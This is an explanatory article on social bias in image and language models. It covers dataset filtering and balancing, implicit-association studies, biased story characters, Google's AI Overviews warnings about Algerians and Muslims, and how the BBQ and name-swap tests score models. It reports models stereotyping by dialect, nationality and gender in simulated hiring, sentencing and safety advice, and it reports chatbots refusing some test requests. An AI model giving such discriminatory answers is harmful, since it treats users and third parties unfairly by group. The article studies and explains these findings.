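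The regression also combined tests of social bias with tests on flowers and weapons. Models that performed better on ordinary image tasks tended to associate flowers and instruments more strongly with pleasantness, but for social groups the relationship between performance and strength of association was weak, absent or reversed. DFN's high coefficient could therefore partly reflect better models' stronger association of flowers with pleasantness rather than social bias.

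Pleasantness is also a narrow measure of bias. In the gender tests, a positive score meant that women were more closely associated with pleasant things than men were, so the tests didn't measure occupational stereotypes, such as linking women with nursing and men with surgery. When the researchers compared photos of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average result for race was the opposite of what they expected. The study is good evidence that the dataset matters more than the architecture among models of this kind, but weaker evidence that neural filtering strengthens harmful stereotypes.

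Its result on dataset size conflicts with *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), which audited models trained on LAION's smaller and larger datasets and attributed an increase in measured bias to the growth of the dataset. But LAION had also loosened its similarity cut-off for the larger dataset, so size wasn't the only difference between the two.

### Labeling the people in LAION-400M

To trace a model's bias to its data, researchers need to know who appears in the pictures, and captions often omit this. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in nearly the whole dataset. They could still download about 91% of the images. Detection software drew 277 million boxes around people, and the researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because gender was too hard to judge. This left almost 200 million boxes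 in 108 million images.

The labels describe how people look, which may differ from how they identify. For gender, three multimodal models (which take both images and text) labeled a sample of boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers mostly kept examples all three agreed on, and trained a smaller classifier on them to label the rest. For race and ethnicity, they first searched for images whose captions contained words related to seven groups, such as names of countries, then repeated the procedure with labels for those groups.

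Two people checked 648 of the images by hand. Neither found a man labelled as a woman or a woman labelled as a man, though the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. For race, agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a human, almost the same as the 0.654 between the two humans. All of these judgements are uncertain, however, and people often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

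Men accounted for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. About 28% of the boxes showed people who looked White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

The researchers then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They excluded images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. A change of +100% means the group's share doubled.

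| Group | Change in share among captions with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so a 206% increase would raise a group's share from 2% of the labeled images to about 6% of those with crime words. White people are by far the largest group, so they could still be the majority in images with crime words despite the 22% decrease.

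A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim, a police officer or an actor in a thriller rather than a criminal. A photo library full of war reporting would raise the figure for Middle Eastern people even if every caption were accurate and sympathetic. A model trained to match pictures with captions would still get many examples that connect Middle Eastern faces with words about crime.

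Sentiment software rated 40% of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women. Girrbach and colleagues also used pointwise mutual information to find the topics most distinctive of each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women.

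### How much the data predicts

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether gender associations in the data predicted those in trained models. They used thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only men or only women and calculated the proportion that showed women.

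To measure the same associations in 12 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the researchers compared each word's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men. For image generation, they used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both trained on parts of LAION-5B. They aimed to get 100 usable pictures for each word and calculated the proportion that showed women.

A straight line fitted the results fairly well. For one CLIP model, *R*² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photos the researchers used to represent women and men. It was about 0.64 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, *R*² was lower with a second list of words that had more adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues summarize the main results by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

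*R*² compares the line's errors with the errors from guessing the average for every word:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A value of 0.64 means that the line accounts for 64% of the variation between words, not that 64% of the bias came from the data or that balancing the data would remove 64% of it.

*R*² also doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the bias in its training data. Suppose women appear in 20% of a dataset's pictures of engineers, 50% of its pictures of teachers and 80% of its pictures of nurses. If an image generator draws women in 5%, 50% and 95% of its pictures of these jobs, the points lie on a straight line and *R*² is 1, although the generator has made the stereotypes stronger. *R*² would also be 1 for a generator that drew women in 0%, 30% and 60% of its pictures, which is less often than in the dataset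 for every job.

The model didn't necessarily add the remaining 30–40% of the variation. Some of it is measurement error, and some may come from indirect links in the data. If "cockpit" often appears with men and "pilot" often appears with "cockpit", a model could associate pilots with men even if pictures captioned "pilot" were balanced. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points, so the straight line wasn't the main limitation.

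The strong relationship across so many words makes it hard to argue that gender bias in these models is mainly a product of their architecture. But it is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data to test whether its bias would change as predicted. Both versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, so the result may not apply to current image generators, whose developers may use different data and add later corrections.

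For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White. The +206% for Middle Eastern people therefore describes LAION-400M's captions. The study did not measure whether CLIP or Stable Diffusion learned a similarly strong association from them.

### When removing explicit images removes women

OpenAI compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered images when it developed its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes classifiers that removed violent and sexual images. The developers set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images didn't violate OpenAI's rules.

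To check the effect of filtering, the developers trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

OpenAI offers two explanations. The dataset may have contained more sexualized pictures of women, so that even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women, and the classifiers may also have been biased. Word counts from the captions supported the general finding, as the filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

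That difference is modest. If the two words had been equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That seems too small to explain why female chief executives nearly disappeared, so the filters may have affected pictures of businesswomen more than average. It's hard to know because OpenAI didn't publish a count for that prompt.

The developers corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight during training. In their example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, cats make up two-thirds of what is left. Counting the training loss on each dog image twice restores the balance.

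To do this without listing every affected group, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Each image's weight was

weight = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In the example with pets, dogs are half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so an ideal classifier would give a dog a 60% probability and a weight of 1.5. A cat would get a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

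The developers needed a fairly crude classifier, because a very accurate one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had made scarcer. They built it on a small CLIP model, so the corrections might also be poor for any groups that CLIP represents poorly.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. The unfiltered generator already drew more male than female chief executives, and OpenAI says that correcting the original dataset's biases was beyond the scope of the work. Reweighting also can't restore variety. If a filter leaves ten of forty pictures of a group, counting each one four times still gives the model only ten different pictures.

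For the next version, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular kinds, such as graphic sexual content. This provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Where false positives fall mainly on one group, a more precise filter is a better remedy than reweighting, because it keeps images that a broader filter would wrongly remove.

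### Balancing the pictures

Developers can also try to remove associations that existed before any filtering. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) by training more than 150 CLIP models on one billion image-caption pairs each. They distinguished representation bias, in which one gender appears more often overall, from association bias, in which an occupation appears more often with one gender.

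The researchers' software chose which image-caption pairs to keep so that women and men were equally common and each occupation was equally common among both. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of women, 900 of them nurses, and 10,000 of men, 100 of them nurses. Deleting 800 pictures of female nurses and 800 of men in other jobs leaves 9,200 pictures of each gender, with 100 nurses in each group. This keeps 92% of the dataset but only 200 of the 1,000 nurses. In their experiments, the researchers could meet their targets while keeping about 90% of the pairs.

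Representation bias was easier to correct than association bias. The researchers gave the models ordinary pictures, most of which didn't show people, and measured whether the models rated "man" as a better match than "woman". Balancing the data reduced this preference, and doing so for only the last 10% of training worked well. Association bias declined gradually with the amount of training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. Late correction was much more effective in Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI, so its success may depend on what developers want to correct.

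The researchers also tried to remove indirect links. A model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So they balanced gender against extra concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase". Compared with balancing only gender and occupations, this further reduced representation bias but worsened association bias, probably because the software couldn't satisfy all the requirements at once.

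Balancing made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because the software had removed more pictures of people than of other things. The researchers then used a newer training method, SigLIP, and first removed pairs whose captions fitted poorly, using a filter similar to CLIP filtering. With these changes, balancing improved caption matching and raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 77.0% to 77.5%.

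They tested these newer models by having each one choose whether a picture of a man or a picture of a woman better matched an occupation. The table shows the difference between how often each model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

| Source of the test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
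| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65%. Balancing helped, but left most of the largest gaps in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing data from the start of training and combining this with other methods.

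The method also corrects only the associations a developer lists. These experiments covered gender and occupation, so they would not have corrected the association between Middle Eastern people and crime words. To correct it, a developer would need usable ethnicity labels for the pictures, and two human annotators often disagreed on those labels. The developer would also have to decide how often each group should appear with crime words.

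## Associations that remain in chatbots after post-training

Most people use these models as chatbots, after post-training, which could in principle correct bias that remains after filtering and balancing. Human raters will mark down an answer that calls immigrants dangerous, and after enough such ratings the chatbot learns to reject the claim.

A rater usually judges one exchange at a time, much as a toxicity classifier scores one page at a time. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about nurses, and 95 of the nurses are women. No single story gives a rater a reason to object, so the ratings do little to change the proportion. Post-training can therefore stop a chatbot from agreeing that nursing is women's work without removing the association from its stories, recommendations and advice. To find such an association, researchers have to compare many answers to prompts that differ only in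 a name, a dialect or a nationality.

### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. Their materials included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to various adjectives.

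The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives it associated most strongly with them included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When they gave it text in African American English without mentioning race, the list began with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud".

They then compared GPT-3, which had no training with human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. The table gives the average favorability of each model's adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

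| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. The gap widened because answers about African Americans improved, not because judgments of dialect speakers got worse. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. A more cautious reading is that the training changed answers to prompts that named the group and had little effect on prompts that only hinted at it. OpenAI may also have made changes other than the feedback between the two models.

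The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Across the models, the occupations linked most strongly with African American English were less prestigious, although this link explained only 19% of the variation in prestige. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant's text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These differences show that dialect can affect a model's decision, but the only evidence in these trials was an unrelated tweet, whereas a real case file would contain much more.

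Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice against African American English comes from pretraining data, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filtered out open racism and trained against it because they knew it was there, but they had no step aimed at prejudice against a dialect. Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect.

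*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven recent models on a Dutch street dialect. All of them tended to pair Straattaal words with names that suggest a migration background, and standard Dutch words with other names. The tendency was minimal in Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It increased when the prompt named the dialect and the ethnic categories, and scores in the larger models approached the maximum.

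This result doesn't quite match the American one, where naming the group produced more favorable answers. The Dutch test measured which names models associate with the dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues measured which traits models associate with speakers of the American dialect. A model may link Straattaal with migrants' names partly because it has learned who speaks it, and a more capable model would have learned this better. That knowledge would not explain a model calling those speakers lazy.

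### Models that pass the direct tests

BBQ is a question set that tests whether a model answers by stereotype. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that on ambiguous BBQ questions, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other chatbots an indirect test, based on the same psychological test that others had adapted for word embeddings.

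The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two labels beside each, such as "girl" or "boy". If *a* and *b* are the labels, *A* and *B* are the words stereotypically linked with each, and *N*(*a*, *A*) is the number of words from *A* that receive label *a*, then

bias = *N*(*a*, *A*) / [*N*(*a*, *A*) + *N*(*a*, *B*)] + *N*(*b*, *B*) / [*N*(*b*, *A*) + *N*(*b*, *B*)] − 1

The score is 1 if every label follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no overall tendency, and −1 if every label goes against the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 labeled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were in science and mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another answer, it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

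That second result probably overstates racial bias, since "black" and "white" have unpleasant and pleasant connotations in English that have nothing to do with people. When the researchers used names instead of colors, they found a smaller bias against African and Arab names and none against Asian or Hispanic names.

Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health, and found a significant bias for 19 of them. One of the 19, on sexual orientation, favored gay people. The *t* statistic across all prompts, 76.39, is large mainly because there were so many of them. Dividing it by the square root of the number of prompts gives an effect size of 0.42, so the average bias score was 0.42 standard deviations above zero. Models with more parameters tended to have higher scores.

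The researchers also asked models to make decisions. For example, a model would invent short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, and to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones. Across all the models, the effect size for decisions was 0.22. If each prompt produced one decision between two options, the models chose the option that disadvantages the marginalized group about 61% of the time, where 50% would show no bias.

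### Do the associations predict decisions?

Critics often object that word tests may measure a habit of language that has little influence on what a model does when someone relies on it. Psychologists have long disputed the same point about the human test, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are mixed for both people and language models.

Researchers tested whether biased word associations are linked to discriminatory decisions by having GPT-4 do a word association test and then make a related decision in the same answer. A one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions 50% of the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time.

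This is weaker evidence than it seems. Bai and colleagues point out that they designed the decisions to mirror the word tests, so the two were already similar. GPT-4 could also see its own word list when it made the decision, and might have matched its answer to the list. An employer's software wouldn't normally sort words into "girl" and "boy" before making a decision.

GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Asking a chatbot to assess applicants one by one may therefore give fairer results than asking it to divide two jobs between two people. But many real decisions require comparing applicants, because employers have more applicants than jobs.

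A study of medical tasks gives the tests some further support. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found implicit bias in all ten models they tested, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations were significantly more likely to make discriminatory choices in the medical tasks, though these were also test cases and involved no actual patients. Given these studies, a high association score is a reasonable warning that a model needs closer testing, but nobody can convert a score of 0.61 into a number of patients who would receive worse care. Bai and colleagues recommend using the scores for diagnosis rather than aiming for zero on every one, because a model that had learned no stereotypes might be unable to recognize one.

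### Extra reasoning on unfamiliar pairings

Newer chatbots often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens in this reasoning for *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, a preprint that led to a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. People in the human test take longer over pairings that seem odd to them, and a model might similarly use more reasoning on such pairings.

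Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, then stated a rule. One rule paired men with career and women with family, and another reversed the pairing. The prompt then gave a single word, such as "Steve", and asked for its category. The two rules are equally simple, so a model that only applied the rule should need about the same amount of reasoning for each. The researchers ran ten tests with 20 wordings of the question, sending 12,920 requests to each of three commercial models. They also tested two open models.

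OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern in eight tests, but with effect sizes of only 0.12 to 0.72. The open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens on unusual pairings in most tests.

Like the other models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association in tests of flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people. But on race and gender, it used about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think Anthropic's safety training is the likely reason. Claude often discussed bias in its reasoning and mentioned the psychological test by its initials 1,672 times. But most of those mentions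 came under the rules that went against stereotypes, where Claude used fewer tokens, so recognizing the test doesn't explain the reversal.

The models also differed in which requests they refused. Claude refused 21% of requests and o3-mini refused 6%. Of Claude's refusals, 84% came when the rule matched the stereotype, whereas 85% of o3-mini's came when the rule went against it. The two developers' safety training had apparently discouraged opposite pairings. Almost all refusals occurred in the tests of race, and the researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison because they tend to be long.

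Token counts are an indirect measure of bias. A model might use more tokens on an odd rule because it checks whether the user meant it. The effect also appeared for flowers and insects, where the association harms no one. All five models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the pattern and Claude's exception to it may not hold today.

It is still unclear whether reasoning makes a chatbot's answers less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning lowered the scores of some kinds of model but not others. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

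### Who appears in the stories

Stories are closer to ordinary chatbot use than word lists are. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which researchers asked six models to continue an opening such as "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.'" They varied the animal and the setting and collected 23,800 continuations. The models made 41% of the animals male and 2% female, and kept the other 57% neutral by using "it" or avoiding pronouns. About 95% of the animals given a gender were therefore male.

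People also favor male animals, but they make fewer animals gender-neutral. In earlier research, 1,300 participants completed the same kind of story, and every animal was more likely to be male than female. Melanie Walsh, senior author of the chatbot study, suspects that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has removed most of the female animals as a side effect. If so, post-training replaced one imbalance with another. Her explanation fits the results, but the researchers tested finished models, so they couldn't observe what training had changed.

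GPT-5.1 made 65% of the animal characters male and Gemini 2.5 made 63% male, while Olmo 3 made 12% male and 85% neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the largest share female, at only 4%.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, examined human characters in about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Most of the researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need it, but they released their code and data so others can check the results.

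Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model invented everything else. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the story, and the researchers looked for combinations that were at least twice as common as expected and unlikely to be due to chance. Their measure, called lift, is the ratio computed earlier for immigrants and crime. If 3% of all characters worked in finance and 9% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3.

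The search produced 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as the one between being old and being retired. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype, and the researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. By this standard, every model had harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 harmless ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

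About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten prompt languages. For instance, English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while stories linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A developer who tested only in English would miss many of these associations.

The counts depend on the panel, which was 90% White and might not recognize a stereotype familiar in India or Ukraine. Lift also measures how unusual a combination is rather than how often it occurs, so 91% of the Jewish characters in the example work outside finance despite a lift of 3. The most important finding is that all 23 models showed such patterns, although leading models now score almost perfectly on BBQ. Detecting the excess of Jewish bankers requires comparing hundreds of stories, because a Jewish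 banker in any one story is unremarkable.

### Alone with an Algerian

In August 2026, people noticed a similar difference in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes at the top of search results. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout typed "je suis seule avec un italien" ("I'm alone with an Italian", with "alone" in the feminine). The model wrote that she should enjoy the Italian charm, but listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When she replaced "italien" with "algérien", the second sentence of the summary already gave the numbers for calling the police and texting emergency services.

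English searches had produced similar answers. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) report typing "I'm alone with an African" and being told to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got a similar answer for "an Indian". In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a harmful answer about Muslims, but did not get one when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu".

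Tangermann and Christian published their article on 20 August and credited a Reddit user with discovering the problem. Mitra, an information retrieval researcher, saw an Instagram post about the Muslim query the same day. Saliou presents the comedian's French video as the start of the affair but dates it to 23 August, three days later. The video brought the problem to a wider public.

Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged on 20 August that such results were not what they should be and promised corrections. A few days later, the same searches reportedly gave neutral answers with a request for more context. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and publish them without human review, and this one summarizes another site's report, so its details need confirmation. The article also dates the comedian's video to mid-August.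 If Saliou's later date is right, the French searches were still producing the warnings three days after Google admitted the problem.

Saliou repeated the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favorable answers for the Western nationalities she tried than for several African nationalities. All three presented Roma people as dangerous. The problem therefore extended beyond Google's search page, though a journalist's trials aren't enough to reliably estimate how often each chatbot gives such answers.

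### Tracing an answer to its source

The obvious explanation is that the models learned from the web to associate Algerians with danger, but several other causes could produce the same answers. News reports about crime and immigration could produce that association without any hateful pages, and filters would keep most of these reports.

AI Overviews draw on web pages that Google finds when the user searches. A search that mentions an Italian might bring up dating advice, and one that mentions an Algerian might bring up reports of assaults. Even a model with no association of its own could then write very different summaries. Other chatbots can also search the web, so Saliou's results don't rule this out unless search was switched off.

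Post-training may have contributed as well. Developers train chatbots to give emergency numbers to users who might be in danger, and "I'm alone with an Algerian" doesn't make clear whether the user is. Even a weak association between Algerians and danger could be enough to trigger the safety advice. Post-training would then have turned an association from pretraining into an instruction to call the police. Bai and colleagues suggest that feedback based on comparing answers could also amplify biases already in the data.

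The wording of the searches also makes alarmed answers more likely. People rarely say they are alone with someone unless they are worried or hopeful, and the phrase doesn't indicate which. In the StereoTales experiment, an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not. A small change in a prompt can therefore alter how much of an association appears in the answer, even with the same training data.

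Chance matters too, because chatbots often choose their words partly at random. Mitra thinks this randomness, along with users' locations and the time of the search, may explain why people got different results. Suppose a chatbot gives a warning 30% of the time regardless of nationality. Someone who tries Algerian and Italian once each has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a warning only for the Algerian, and is more likely to post that result than one showing no difference. Several people found differences that disadvantaged similar groups, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it could easily have exaggerated the contrast in any one screenshot.

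Google could separate these causes by running the searches hundreds of times with web results switched off, then repeating them on the model as it was before post-training. It could also count how often the training data mentions Algerians and Italians near words for danger. Outsiders can vary the wording and repeat the searches, but they don't have the earlier model or the data.

Le Jeune and colleagues, working from outside the companies, argue that the cause is probably structural, and suggest shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods. Their study covered models from ten companies, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Shared pretraining data is a plausible cause because so many developers start from Common Crawl, but companies also train models on text written by other models, which could spread an association without any new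 web pages. Similar answers from different chatbots are good evidence of a common cause, but much weaker evidence that the cause is unfiltered or badly filtered web text.

Open models such as Olmo 3, one of the six that wrote the animal stories, allow a better test of Walsh's explanation. Olmo 3's developers have described its data in detail, so a researcher could count the pronouns used for bears and rabbits in that data, then give the story openings to the model before and after post-training. If the model wrote mostly male animals before post-training and mostly neutral ones after, that would support the explanation.

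## The bias tests developers report

People who use a closed model can't inspect its data or its earlier versions, so they depend largely on the tests its developer publishes. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model, its testing and its limits. To test for bias against social groups, Anthropic uses BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a public set of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI has mostly used its own test, which changes the user's name.

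### How BBQ scores a model

Researchers at New York University released BBQ in 2021. Its roughly 58,000 questions are in English and draw on stereotypes common in the United States. They cover nine characteristics, including age, gender, nationality, race and religion. Each question describes two people from different groups and offers three answers: one person, the other person, or "unknown".

An invented question in this format might read, "An immigrant and a man from the town were in the car park when a phone disappeared from a car. Who stole the phone?" This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that tends to pick the immigrant is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds evidence, such as "Cameras showed the man from the town breaking the car's window and taking the phone", which makes him the right answer. A model can get this wrong by blaming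 the immigrant or by answering "unknown". Other versions swap the two people's roles or ask a favorable question, such as who reported the theft, for which the stereotyped answer is the man from the town.

For disambiguated questions, the bias score is

*s* = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

The score is 1 if every definite answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every one goes against it, and 0 if the two kinds are equally common. Suppose the evidence fits the stereotype in 50 questions and contradicts it in another 50. A model gets 48 of the first 50 right and answers "unknown" to the other two. Of the second 50, it gets 44 right, gives the stereotyped answer to four and answers "unknown" to two. That makes 52 stereotyped answers out of 96 definite ones, so the score is 2 × 52/96 − 1, or about 0.08. The model is right 96% of the time when the evidence fits the stereotype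 and 88% of the time when it doesn't.

For ambiguous questions, the same expression is multiplied by the model's error rate:

*s* = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1]

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 95 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to four of the other five. Its accuracy is 0.95, so its score is (1 − 0.95) × (2 × 4/5 − 1), or 0.03. Because "unknown" is always the right answer to an ambiguous question, the formula reduces to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions, which here is (4 − 1)/100.

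### What a near-zero score can hide

The ambiguous score combines how often a model guesses with how one-sided its guesses are, so very different models can get the same score. The four models below are invented.

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped answers | Answers against the stereotype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B | 95 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 85 | 9 | 6 | 0.03 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

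Model A rarely guesses, but its guesses always match the stereotype. Model C guesses five times as often, and its guesses match the stereotype only slightly more often than not. Model D has a perfect bias score even though it accuses someone without evidence in 60 of 100 cases. Readers can tell these models apart if developers publish accuracy alongside the bias score.

Averaging across categories can also hide opposite biases. If a model scores 0.10 on questions about nationality and −0.10 on an equal number about gender, its overall score is 0. A model that answers "unknown" to everything gets a perfect score on ambiguous questions, and only its poor accuracy on disambiguated questions shows that it is ignoring evidence.

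The main concern with Model B is how it would answer if "unknown" weren't an option. Four of its five guesses followed the stereotype, though five guesses are too few to establish a tendency. Bai and colleagues found with GPT-4 that a model can do well on BBQ's ambiguous questions and still make biased choices when it has to pick someone.

BBQ's questions have also been public since 2021, so copies and discussions of them have probably entered web crawls. A model could learn to recognize the format and answer "unknown" without becoming any less likely to stereotype in a story. A near-perfect BBQ score is good evidence that a model won't openly accuse someone because of their group when it can decline to answer, but weak evidence about anything else.

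### Changing only the user's name

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a bias test designed for ordinary conversations. It distinguishes first-person fairness, which concerns how a chatbot treats its own users, from third-person fairness, which concerns how institutions use AI to make decisions about people. OpenAI studied first-person fairness because people use ChatGPT for many tasks, such as drafting a resume or asking for entertainment tips, that differ from the hiring and credit decisions in most fairness research. Users often reveal their names when they ask for help with an email, and ChatGPT can remember a name in later conversations.

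OpenAI's test sends the same request under two names, such as John and Amanda, and compares the answers. OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, without telling it which name went with which answer. GPT-4o also looked for patterns in real ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers could see trends without reading users' chats.

Some differences between the answers are due to chance. Suppose many users ask for a career suggestion, and each request goes to the chatbot once with the name John and once with the name Amanda. In 5% of pairs, John gets engineering and Amanda gets nursing, and in 4% the reverse happens. Only the difference of one percentage point can be attributed to the names. To detect such small effects, OpenAI studied responses across millions of real requests.

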